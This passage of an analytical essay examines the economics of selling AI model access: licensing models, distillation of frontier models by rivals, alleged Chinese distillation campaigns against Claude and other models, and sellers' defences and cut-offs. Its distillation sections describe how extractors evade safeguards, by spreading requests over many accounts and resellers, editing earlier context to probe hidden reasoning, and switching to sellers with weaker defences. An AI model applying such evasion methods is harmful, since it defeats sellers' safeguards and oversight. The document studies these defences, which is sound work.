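The comparison fails most seriously when customers use tokens for research. A royalty preserves the leader's advantage because the follower pays it on every unit. Suppose the follower in the example instead spends 50 on tokens once and uses the answers to redesign its factory, cutting its costs to 40. It then competes as an equal and owes nothing more. The leader ends up with 450 instead of 625, because it has in effect sold a fixed-fee licence for 50 when it needed at least 225. It could try to charge more for research,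 but it may not know what a customer's requests are for, and another seller might do the work for 50.

A call centre that uses a model to answer customers pays for every conversation, so its fees work like a royalty. A rival AI company that uses the model to write better training software pays once and keeps the software. Per-token pricing therefore protects the model's developer less against rival AI companies than against other customers, even though the rivals are the most able to catch up.

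### Discouraging research and reassuring buyers

Gallini (1984) argued in *Deterrence by market sharing* that a firm may also license its technology to a rival to weaken the rival's motive to do its own research.

Suppose the follower can spend 300 on a research project with an even chance of cutting its production cost to 25. Success would give it a profit of 900 and leave the leader with 225. Without a licence, the follower earns 100, so success would add 800. An even chance of that is worth 400, which is more than the project costs, so the follower goes ahead. With a licence, it already earns 400 before the fee, so success would add only 500. An even chance of that is worth 250, so the follower drops the project. The leader can expect 425 if the research happens, but licensing its process could earn it up to 600, because the follower would pay as much as 200 to avoid the cost and risk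 of the project.

A company or government that can rent a good model has less reason to pay for training its own, so a leader that withholds its model gives others more reason to build one. Renting is unlikely to discourage the largest rivals from developing their own models. Google, for example, offers Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to its cloud customers but continues to develop Gemini. Some governments may also want their own model because they don't trust a foreign supplier, and cheap access does little to change that.

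A leader may also use licences to choose its competitors. *Choosing the Competition and Patent Licensing* (Rockett, 1990) describes a market in which a patent is about to expire and two firms of different strength are waiting to enter. The patent owner can remain dominant after the patent expires by licensing the weaker firm early.

Suppose the strong firm could make the product for 40, like the leader, but would have to spend 350 to enter. Against the leader alone it would earn 400, so it would enter, and the leader would also earn 400. If a weak firm with costs of 52 is already in the market, the strong firm would earn only 324, so it would stay out. The leader would then earn 576, which is 176 more than if the strong firm entered. Licensing the weak firm is therefore profitable as long as it costs the leader less than 176 before the patent expires.

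An AI developer rarely has this much choice, because its strongest competitors are already in the market and its models lose their edge without any patent expiring. It might still prefer a market where many firms build applications on its model to one where a few of them grow large enough to train their own models.

A firm may also license its technology to competitors to reassure buyers. A customer that has rebuilt its business around one supplier's product has to worry that the supplier will raise the price. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that a monopolist can gain by inviting later competition if buyers face large setup costs.

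Suppose a service costs 20 a year to supply and is worth 100 a year to a customer for two years, but the customer must first spend 130 adapting its software. Once the customer has spent that money, a seller with no competitors can charge 100 in the second year. A customer that foresees this won't sign up unless the seller pays it 30, and such an offer would also attract people who take the money and never use the service. If the seller licenses a competitor that enters in the second year, the price falls to about 20 and the customer gains 80 that year. The customer can then pay 50 in the first year and still break even, so the seller earns 30 from a customer it would otherwise have lost. If setup costs are small, the seller can usually attract customers without a competitor, for example by charging less in the first year.

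Quality raises a similar problem because it's hard to specify in a contract. Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987), which draws partly on the semiconductor industry, shows that a firm can make its promise of good quality believable by licensing competitors. The suppliers then have to compete on quality, so buyers order more, and the extra demand may outweigh any increase in costs.

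AI customers worry that a developer will raise its prices or make the model behind the service worse. Competition between developers already reassures them somewhat, because a customer can move its software to another model at some cost. Releasing the weights reassures them more, because the developer can't later raise the price of copies that other people hold, or make those copies worse.

### Why several sellers license what one would withhold

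Arora and Fosfuri compared two effects of a licence on the firm that grants it. The revenue effect is the money the firm collects from the licensee, and the rent dissipation effect is the profit it loses because the licensee now competes with it. A sole producer won't license a competitor if a monopoly would earn more than two firms combined, as is typical. But when other firms share the market, they bear part of the loss from the added competition.

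In the duopoly example, suppose every firm with the technology can make the product for 40. One firm alone earns 900, two firms earn 400 each, and three earn 225 each. A monopolist that licensed one competitor and took all of its profit as a fee would get 800, so it refuses. A firm that already has one competitor would get 450 by licensing a third firm on the same terms, compared with 400 if it refused. The third firm's entry lowers the two original firms' combined profit by 350, which is more than the 225 fee, but the firm that sells the licence bears only half of that loss.

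The other firm can do the same. The table shows what one firm earns, depending on what both do.

| | Other firm doesn't license | Other firm licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't license | 400 | 225 |
| Firm licenses | 450 | 288 |

Each firm earns more by licensing, whatever the other firm does, so both license, and each ends up with 288 instead of 400. If firms could grant any number of licences at no cost, and their products were identical, each would always want one more licensee than its competitor, and the number of licences would never settle. In the model, the cost of arranging each licence and the differences between products prevent this.

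Whether a firm gains by licensing depends on how much of the licensee's profit it can collect. The first firm to license needs at least 78% of that profit to gain, but once it has licensed, the other firm needs only 56%. If firms can collect a share between 56% and 78%, each refuses to license as long as its competitor refuses, and licenses once its competitor does. Under such conditions, an informal understanding among AI developers to withhold a capability could hold, but one defection might end it.

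Firms license more when their products are similar, because a new competitor then takes sales from every producer, not mainly from the firm that sold it the license. According to Arora and Fosfuri, the chemical industry fits this prediction, with extensive licensing in petrochemicals, where products are much alike, and limited licensing in pharmaceuticals, where they differ. Research laboratories without factories license more than large producers because they have few sales to lose, and their presence leads the producers to license more too. Before the Second World War, the leading chemical companies avoided this competition by forming cartels that strictly controlled licensing.

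Company data also show the loss of market share, though only as a correlation. *I never promised you a rose garden* finds that companies that license out valuable technology tend to have slower market share growth, and that they demand stronger payment terms to compensate. Companies might also license because they already expect to lose market share, which would produce the same pattern.

AI developers probably have a stronger incentive to sell than chemical companies do. Suppose a start-up wants to rent a model for a coding assistant that will compete with Anthropic's own. If Anthropic refuses and OpenAI rents it a similar model, the competing assistant appears anyway and Anthropic loses the revenue. Anthropic would do better to rent the model at any price above the cost of serving the start-up. But if the leading model is much better than the alternatives, refusing keeps a competitor weaker.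 A single leader far ahead of other developers therefore has more reason to withhold its model than any one of several close competitors does.

As in Samuelson's example, a US developer has no reason to consider the losses that its foreign sales cause other US firms. A government could restrict such sales as the chemical cartels did, but it would have to weigh those losses against the benefits to US firms that sell or use AI.

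A company that makes its money elsewhere may even give its technology away. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), argued that secrecy and patents were unlikely to protect AI leaders for long, but that control of computing power and data would keep the industry concentrated. They thought the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness as a weapon against its competitors, and named Meta as the likely candidate. Such a company would lose few model sales of its own by releasing weights, so most of the lost profits would be those of companies that sell models. They doubted that Meta could sustain the policy under competitive pressure.

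Economists have begun to model AI sales formally, but to answer different questions. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyzes when a dominant provider that also sells applications would give competing applications worse access, for example through technical or contractual terms instead of higher prices. The paper assumes a single dominant provider and leaves competition among several for later work, although it counts three major providers of API access to businesses in April 2026. Results might be quite different with several providers, because an application company that gets poor service from one could switch to another.

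*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market in which one developer sets its licence fee and decides how open to make its AI model, and a second developer enters later. A separate company, the deployer, adapts the model for users. As people use the application, the deployer gets better at adapting the first developer's model, which gives it a reason to stay when the second developer arrives. The paper advises deployers to ask how much of this expertise would carry over to another model. It treats the deployer and the competing developer as different firms, so it doesn't address what happens when an AI company sells to a customer that is trying to overtake it.

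## Copying a model by training on its answers

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's answers, is the most direct way that selling access to a model can pass on some of the ability to make one. The customer pays for the tokens once and keeps whatever its own model has learnt.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student has usually already learnt to write from trillions of tokens of general text. The student's developer chooses prompts that exercise the skills it wants to improve, such as finding faults in software, and can have the teacher turn a few prompts into thousands of variations. The teacher answers each prompt, often several times. The developer filters the answers by running the code, checking mathematical results against known solutions, and discarding duplicates, then trains the student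 to reproduce the answers that remain.

What the student can learn from each answer depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer can see. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Let p(v) be the probability the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) the probability the student gives it. If the developer can see all of the teacher's probabilities, training minimises

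loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the developer has only the text, training minimises

loss = −log q(w)

where w is the token the teacher actually wrote. In both cases, training adds up the loss over every position in every answer.

Suppose the teacher would complete "The bridge failed because of" with "corrosion" 60% of the time, "fatigue" 30% and "overloading" 10%. A student given the full probabilities learns all of this from a single example, while a student given only text learns that "corrosion" was a good answer on one occasion. The second loss, averaged over many answers, equals the first, so the student eventually learns the same thing from text. But it would need about 230 answers to estimate the 30% with a standard error of three percentage points.

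API customers usually get only the text a model writes. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that this rules out distillation in its original technical sense, which needs information the services don't reveal. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, accordingly used "distillation" for any prompting of one model to produce training data for another. Customers may not even get all of the text, because recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and sellers generally hide it.

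A developer can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's answers, write training problems or clean up data the developer already has. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind, in which a model processes a lot of text to produce a small amount of good training data. These requests can look to the seller much like any other customer's data processing.

### What a student can learn from answers

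In an early experiment, models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Their main data set contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 of ChatGPT's answers to set questions, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. They rated around 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

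On tests of factual knowledge, problem solving and programming with right and wrong answers, however, the imitation models did no better than the same models before the training, and sometimes did worse. They had learnt to write confident, well-organised answers, and crowd workers without expertise missed the errors. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. The researchers argued that ChatGPT had learnt far more from the web than the imitation models had, and that a sample perhaps a thousandth the size of the original training data couldn't make up the difference.

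Imitation worked much better for a narrow skill. The researchers took ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about Wikipedia entities. They had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar pairs and trained a model on those alone. The model's accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's.

These results are a poor guide to what distillation can do in 2026, because the students were small and the answers they copied were mostly ordinary chat. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported much larger gains with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. It trained existing open-weight models on about 800,000 selected outputs from R1. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school pupils, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by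 large-scale reinforcement learning instead of on R1's outputs.

Unlike an API customer, DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it could copy the reasoning as well as the final answers. Even when a student can train on the full reasoning, the strongest teacher isn't always the best one. In 2025, the OpenThoughts project got better students from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on the reasoning tests. Lambert describes cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, and calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

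Copied answers help less with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra argues that reinforcement learning produces the largest gains in ability and requires the student model's own attempts. Copied answers mostly prepare the student for this stage by making it good enough to succeed sometimes.

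Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. In 16 attempts, it has about a 15% chance of at least one success to learn from. If the developer first trains it on a teacher model's answers, and this raises its success rate to 20 in 100, the chance becomes 97%. Without a teacher, the model would need about 355 attempts to reach the same 97%. In this example, distillation only saves computing power, so it is most valuable to a developer that is short of chips.

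The Zyphra developer adds that getting the first successes is rarely the main difficulty. Building varied exercises and reliable ways to check the answers is harder, and every developer has to do this engineering for itself. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on copied reasoning. This was less efficient and the model had some odd habits, but it learnt to reason.

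### The alleged campaigns

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The Chinese developers it accuses of copying Claude allegedly got access through resellers and false accounts, so refusing to sell to a rival may not stop it from getting access.

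The accusations began with DeepSeek. Just Security reported that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI said DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's data to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In February 2026, OpenAI told the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and that most such activity came from China, according to Caixin Global.

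Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. The February figures in the table come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June figure comes from a letter to US senators, which Eastland's Bloomberg article *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* described. The September figures come from Anthropic's latest threat report, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is one request and the model's response.

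| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | not given | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
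| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July | over 3.4 million |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic used the same method for both, at least 122 million of the exchanges happened after 5 June. By then, Anthropic had identified the campaign and was about to complain to the Senate, so detecting it evidently didn't stop it.

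Distillers also react quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic made all of these counts from its own records, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. It says it traced the accounts through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It has a commercial and political interest in the result, since its June letter asked Congress to tighten chip controls and penalise the developers concerned.

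An exchange with a model does not necessarily become training data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build training software and research model design, which is closer to ordinary engineering help. Moonshot allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its Kimi models. That would give Moonshot text to train on, but it is also unauthorised resale. Students and professors in China also use unofficial resellers to reach good AI tools. In Thorbecke's (2026) newspaper column, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says it is probably an exaggeration to treat all of their accounts as part of systematic distillation.

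In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, endorsed the accusation by publishing *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also said DeepSeek's often quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of its distilled data.

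The dates in the agencies' account conflict in at least one place. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1, so at most it could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies may have combined several periods in one list, but outsiders can't tell because the agencies haven't published the underlying records.

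None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Reuters found evidence independent of US companies' records when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's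 Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models.

The documents show that distillation from US models is common in China and that researchers often describe it openly. They are much weaker evidence about the largest Chinese models, because most of the examples are of small or specialised ones. Reuters also reported that US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

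There is no agreed line between ordinary distillation and unauthorised copying. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that neither US nor Chinese law gives a clear definition that a company could use as the basis for a lawsuit. The White House treats small or authorised projects as normal and industrial-scale use through fraudulent accounts as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse the two.

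### Core or supplement

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the Chinese companies' work. A large campaign shows that a developer finds the data useful, but not how well the developer would do without it.

The volumes are large enough to matter. Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, was trained on 20 billion tokens of examples after its general training. He thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable.

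On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of this may be repetition, because a long coding session often sends the whole conversation again with each request. But even if only a tenth of the lower figure were usable, that would be more than seven times the size of Olmo 3's set. Models first learn from a much larger body of general text. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, its 2025 model, on about 36 trillion tokens, and the full set of exchanges would be only 4% to 10% of that. Distilled data on this scale could strongly affect the later stages of training, but it couldn't replace the general text used in the first stage.

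Such data is also cheap. At $40 per million tokens, the current list price for Fable 5.2's output, 20 billion tokens would cost $800,000. If the developer discarded nine answers in ten, it would pay $8 million to end up with the same amount. The list price is not adjusted for the profit the seller may lose to a stronger competitor.

Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' progress, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months gained. The developers also need good reinforcement learning systems, and their published research shows that they have them. He saw distillation mainly as a way for companies with few chips to get more computing power, since the seller's chips generate the data. Anthropic had already argued that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too. Both can be right, because the student model's developer still needs its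 own chips to train on that data.

Some of Lambert's analysis is out of date. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have any real effect on its next model, but Anthropic later counted 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

If the Chinese developers lost access to US models, they could replace some of what they copy. The Zyphra developer notes that US companies pay experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields to write out solutions for training their models. China has plenty of such experts, but buying answers from a model is cheaper and easier. The newsletter Interconnect, which is unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, similarly predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have more data of their own.

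A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek, for instance, has developed influential methods for making models cheaper to run, which it couldn't have learnt from Claude's answers.

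A setback of even a few months could matter if AI progress is about to speed up. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of US models they distil, just as AI systems may begin to accelerate AI research. It notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped to train itself. On this view, distillation could matter because of its timing, even if it is a modest part of a follower's work.

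At least one large Chinese company has decided it can do without copying US models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. News outlets gave two explanations: that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and that he thought distilling Claude might let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to move ahead.

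A student model can overtake its teacher. Lambert's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But Anthropic had full access to Opus and could add its own improvements. An outside developer has to wait for each new model to go on sale before copying it, and still has to do its own research to surpass it.

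Copying may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. In an April 2026 White House memo reported by ASIS, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, warned that foreign companies can use distillation to release much cheaper models that seem to match US ones on certain tests. This fits the 2023 finding that a model trained on another's answers does well on tasks that its training data covers heavily and poorly elsewhere. But if the copies are only superficially good, distillation explains less real progress than the agencies suggest.

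On the current evidence, distillation looks more like an important shortcut for the followers than the core of their progress. It probably saves them months in particular skills, especially coding and long tasks with software tools, but they still need a good base model, a large supply of exercises and enough computing power for reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a direct comparison of two flagship models from the same Chinese developer, one trained with data from US models and one without. If developers that lose access fall well behind over their next few releases, the case for the agencies' view will be much stronger.

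### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Anthropic's defences from the autumn of 2026 might eventually provide such a test. On 12 October the company said it had cut distillers' extraction of Claude's hidden reasoning by 90% to 99%, The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the figure excludes ordinary answers, which customers have to be able to read.

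Hiding a model's reasoning withholds the most useful training material from copiers, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to see why the model made a mistake. Google used to show the reasoning of its Gemini models, and some prominent early research on reasoning relied on it. Google soon began hiding it, and Lambert thinks the reason was probably fear of distillation.

Sellers also watch for suspicious use. The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent almost three million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly one per account every 100 seconds. A legitimate business that processes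 documents overnight could look similar for a while. Distillers try to blend in by spreading their requests over many accounts and resellers.

Tighter account checks mostly burden new and small customers. Anthropic has strengthened verification for schools, universities, security researchers and start-ups because distillers most often posed as these customers. A student with a new account may have to wait or give up, while an established company with a signed contract will barely notice the checks.

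Some newer measures restrict the product itself. Developers often edit earlier parts of a conversation before sending it back to a model, for example to shorten it or correct an error. Distillers can do this to probe for hidden reasoning, so Anthropic no longer lets new accounts edit Claude's previous context, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Some developers had to update their software as a result. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where it believes it wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. At that rate, a customer that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked and might have to pay for them.

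The agencies also recommend that sellers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. The Next Web pointed out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a more general method, which changes how a model picks its words so that its reasoning is less useful for training. In their tests, models trained on the altered text learnt less, but the original model's accuracy also fell as the researchers strengthened the effect. Customers may object to covert measures even if the answers stay good. Thorbecke reports that Anthropic removed hidden code that tracked where people were using its Claude Code programming tool after critics called it an invasion of privacy.

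The seller also loses money by turning distillers away. Anthropic says it has refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from them, and with it significant revenue. It expects distillers to keep trying to get round its defences permanently, and says the new ones haven't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt.

One seller's defences can also push distillers towards another seller. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing GLM-5.3, found that the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another US developer. A US government testing centre later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far, although nobody has shown how much of that ability came from distillation. When several companies sell models of similar quality, a distiller needs only one of them to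 have weak defences. Only the seller that tightens its defences loses revenue and inconveniences its customers by doing so, but its competitors get part of the benefit.

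## When customer and seller compete

A rival developer can also gain from a purchased model without training on its answers. The rival's engineers can use the model to write software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips, find out why a run failed, or criticise the design of an experiment.

Rivals evidently want this help. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked Elon Musk's company xAI from using Claude. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), xAI had been using Claude through Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, and was using the tool to help train and test its own model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that the company is "not perfectly good" at stopping other AI companies from using its models internally.

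### How much the help is worth

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. These figures don't show how much faster the companies work. If engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and a model does all of it instantly, they can get at most 43% more done, because the other 70% of their work still takes as long as before.

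Controlled studies have found that AI can either raise or lower programmers' productivity. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. Less experienced developers gained more. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the data unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

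In a 2025 Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers estimated that Claude made them about 50% more productive. METR's first trial is a good reason to be careful with such estimates. But all of these studies used much weaker models than those on sale in late 2026, so the models probably help more now. The two controlled studies also measured ordinary software work, whereas engineers in frontier AI research spend much of their time waiting for computers.

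Suppose a research project takes the leader four weeks of programming and four weeks of training runs. A follower with half as many chips needs four weeks of programming and eight weeks of runs. A new model then halves the programming time of anyone who uses it.

| Who uses the model | Leader's project | Follower's project | Leader's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 1.5 times |
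| Only the leader | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 2 times |
| Both | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.67 times |

The leader gives up part of its advantage when it sells the model to the follower instead of keeping it to itself. But it still ends up further ahead than before the model existed, because programming was a larger part of the leader's work than of the follower's. The leader's advantage shrinks if the follower has as many chips but slower programmers, who need eight weeks instead of four. With the model, the follower's projects then take eight weeks in total, and the leader's advantage falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

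If the model speeds up every developer by the same factor, their order stays the same, although the gaps between them in months get shorter. Coding help probably does less for Chinese developers than for Google, because a shortage of chips limits the Chinese developers more than a shortage of programmers does.

### What a release teaches rivals

Rivals can learn from a new model even if they never buy access to it. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for school pupils. Accuracy rose with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the computing power used for each answer. Each doubling of either brought a roughly similar gain. OpenAI left the actual amounts of computing power off the chart and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

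Rivals could still learn from the chart that the approach worked, that it relied on reinforcement learning, and that more computing power would probably improve it further. This information can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer can think of four ways to build such a model. Each costs $10 million to test, success is worth $100 million, and the developer sees a 20% chance that one of the four works, without knowing which. The first test has a 5% chance of success, so its expected value is only $5 million and the developer doesn't run it. If a competitor's announcement convinces the developer that one of the four must work, the expected cost of finding it is $25 million, and the developer goes ahead. If the developer also learns from the announcement which one works, the cost falls to $10 million.

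DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and released R1 in January 2025. This fits Davidson's view that the chart alone made similar models much easier to build. But DeepSeek already had relevant experience, having published research on reinforcement learning for mathematics in early 2024. The chart also didn't show how to build such a model. DeepSeek reported that it had tried two popular ideas that didn't work: grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible answers.

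OpenAI could not have kept any of this from rivals by refusing to sell them o1. It could have protected the discovery only by saying nothing about it, which is difficult for a company that needs customers and investors.

### What the contracts forbid

The main sellers prohibit customers from using their services to compete with them, but some bans are broader than others. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its services to build "a competing product or service", including by training competing models. The clause also forbids them to help anyone else do so, according to a copy published by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such terms. Google's ban, as Brookings quotes it, covers only developing competing models.

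OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. Customers may, however, use the output to train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service.

The table gives a literal reading of these clauses.

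| What the customer does | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a competing model on the answers | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Has the model write software to train a competing model | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden, since code is output |
| Builds a competing coding tool without training a model | forbidden | not covered | not covered |
| Trains a private model to sort its own documents | allowed unless it competes | allowed unless it competes | expressly allowed |

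Anthropic's clause is so broad that it could cover many ordinary customers. A company that builds a coding or legal assistant on Claude competes with a product Anthropic sells. Anthropic evidently tolerates most of these companies, but they depend on its continued goodwill.

The terms would be hard to enforce in court. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a developer that trains on answers other people have posted online may not have broken one. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in the answers to the customer, so they would struggle to claim that a customer stole them. Mass copying leaves a pattern in the seller's records, but a breach is harder to prove when a customer gets an afternoon's help with code for training a model, because that looks like any other programming and the finished model may show no trace of it. Even if the seller proved a breach,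 a court would have to decide how much the help was worth.

Refusing to serve the customer is much easier. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the contract, *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, Anthropic can suspend access without liability. Brookings says US antitrust law doesn't necessarily prevent this, because even a company with monopoly power is often allowed to refuse to deal with a competitor.

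### Three cut-offs

In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was about to buy the start-up, whose coding tool relied on the model. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Brookings notes that Anthropic was also trying to sell its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the same customers as Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another start-up bought it.

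In August 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with OpenAI's models in coding, writing and safety, and Anthropic said OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before release. Such comparisons between competitors' models are normal in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. It objected to OpenAI's technical staff using Claude more widely, including for coding.

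A year later, OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, had bought Cursor for $60 billion to get a coding product that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, and to withhold new models, including Astra, in the meantime.

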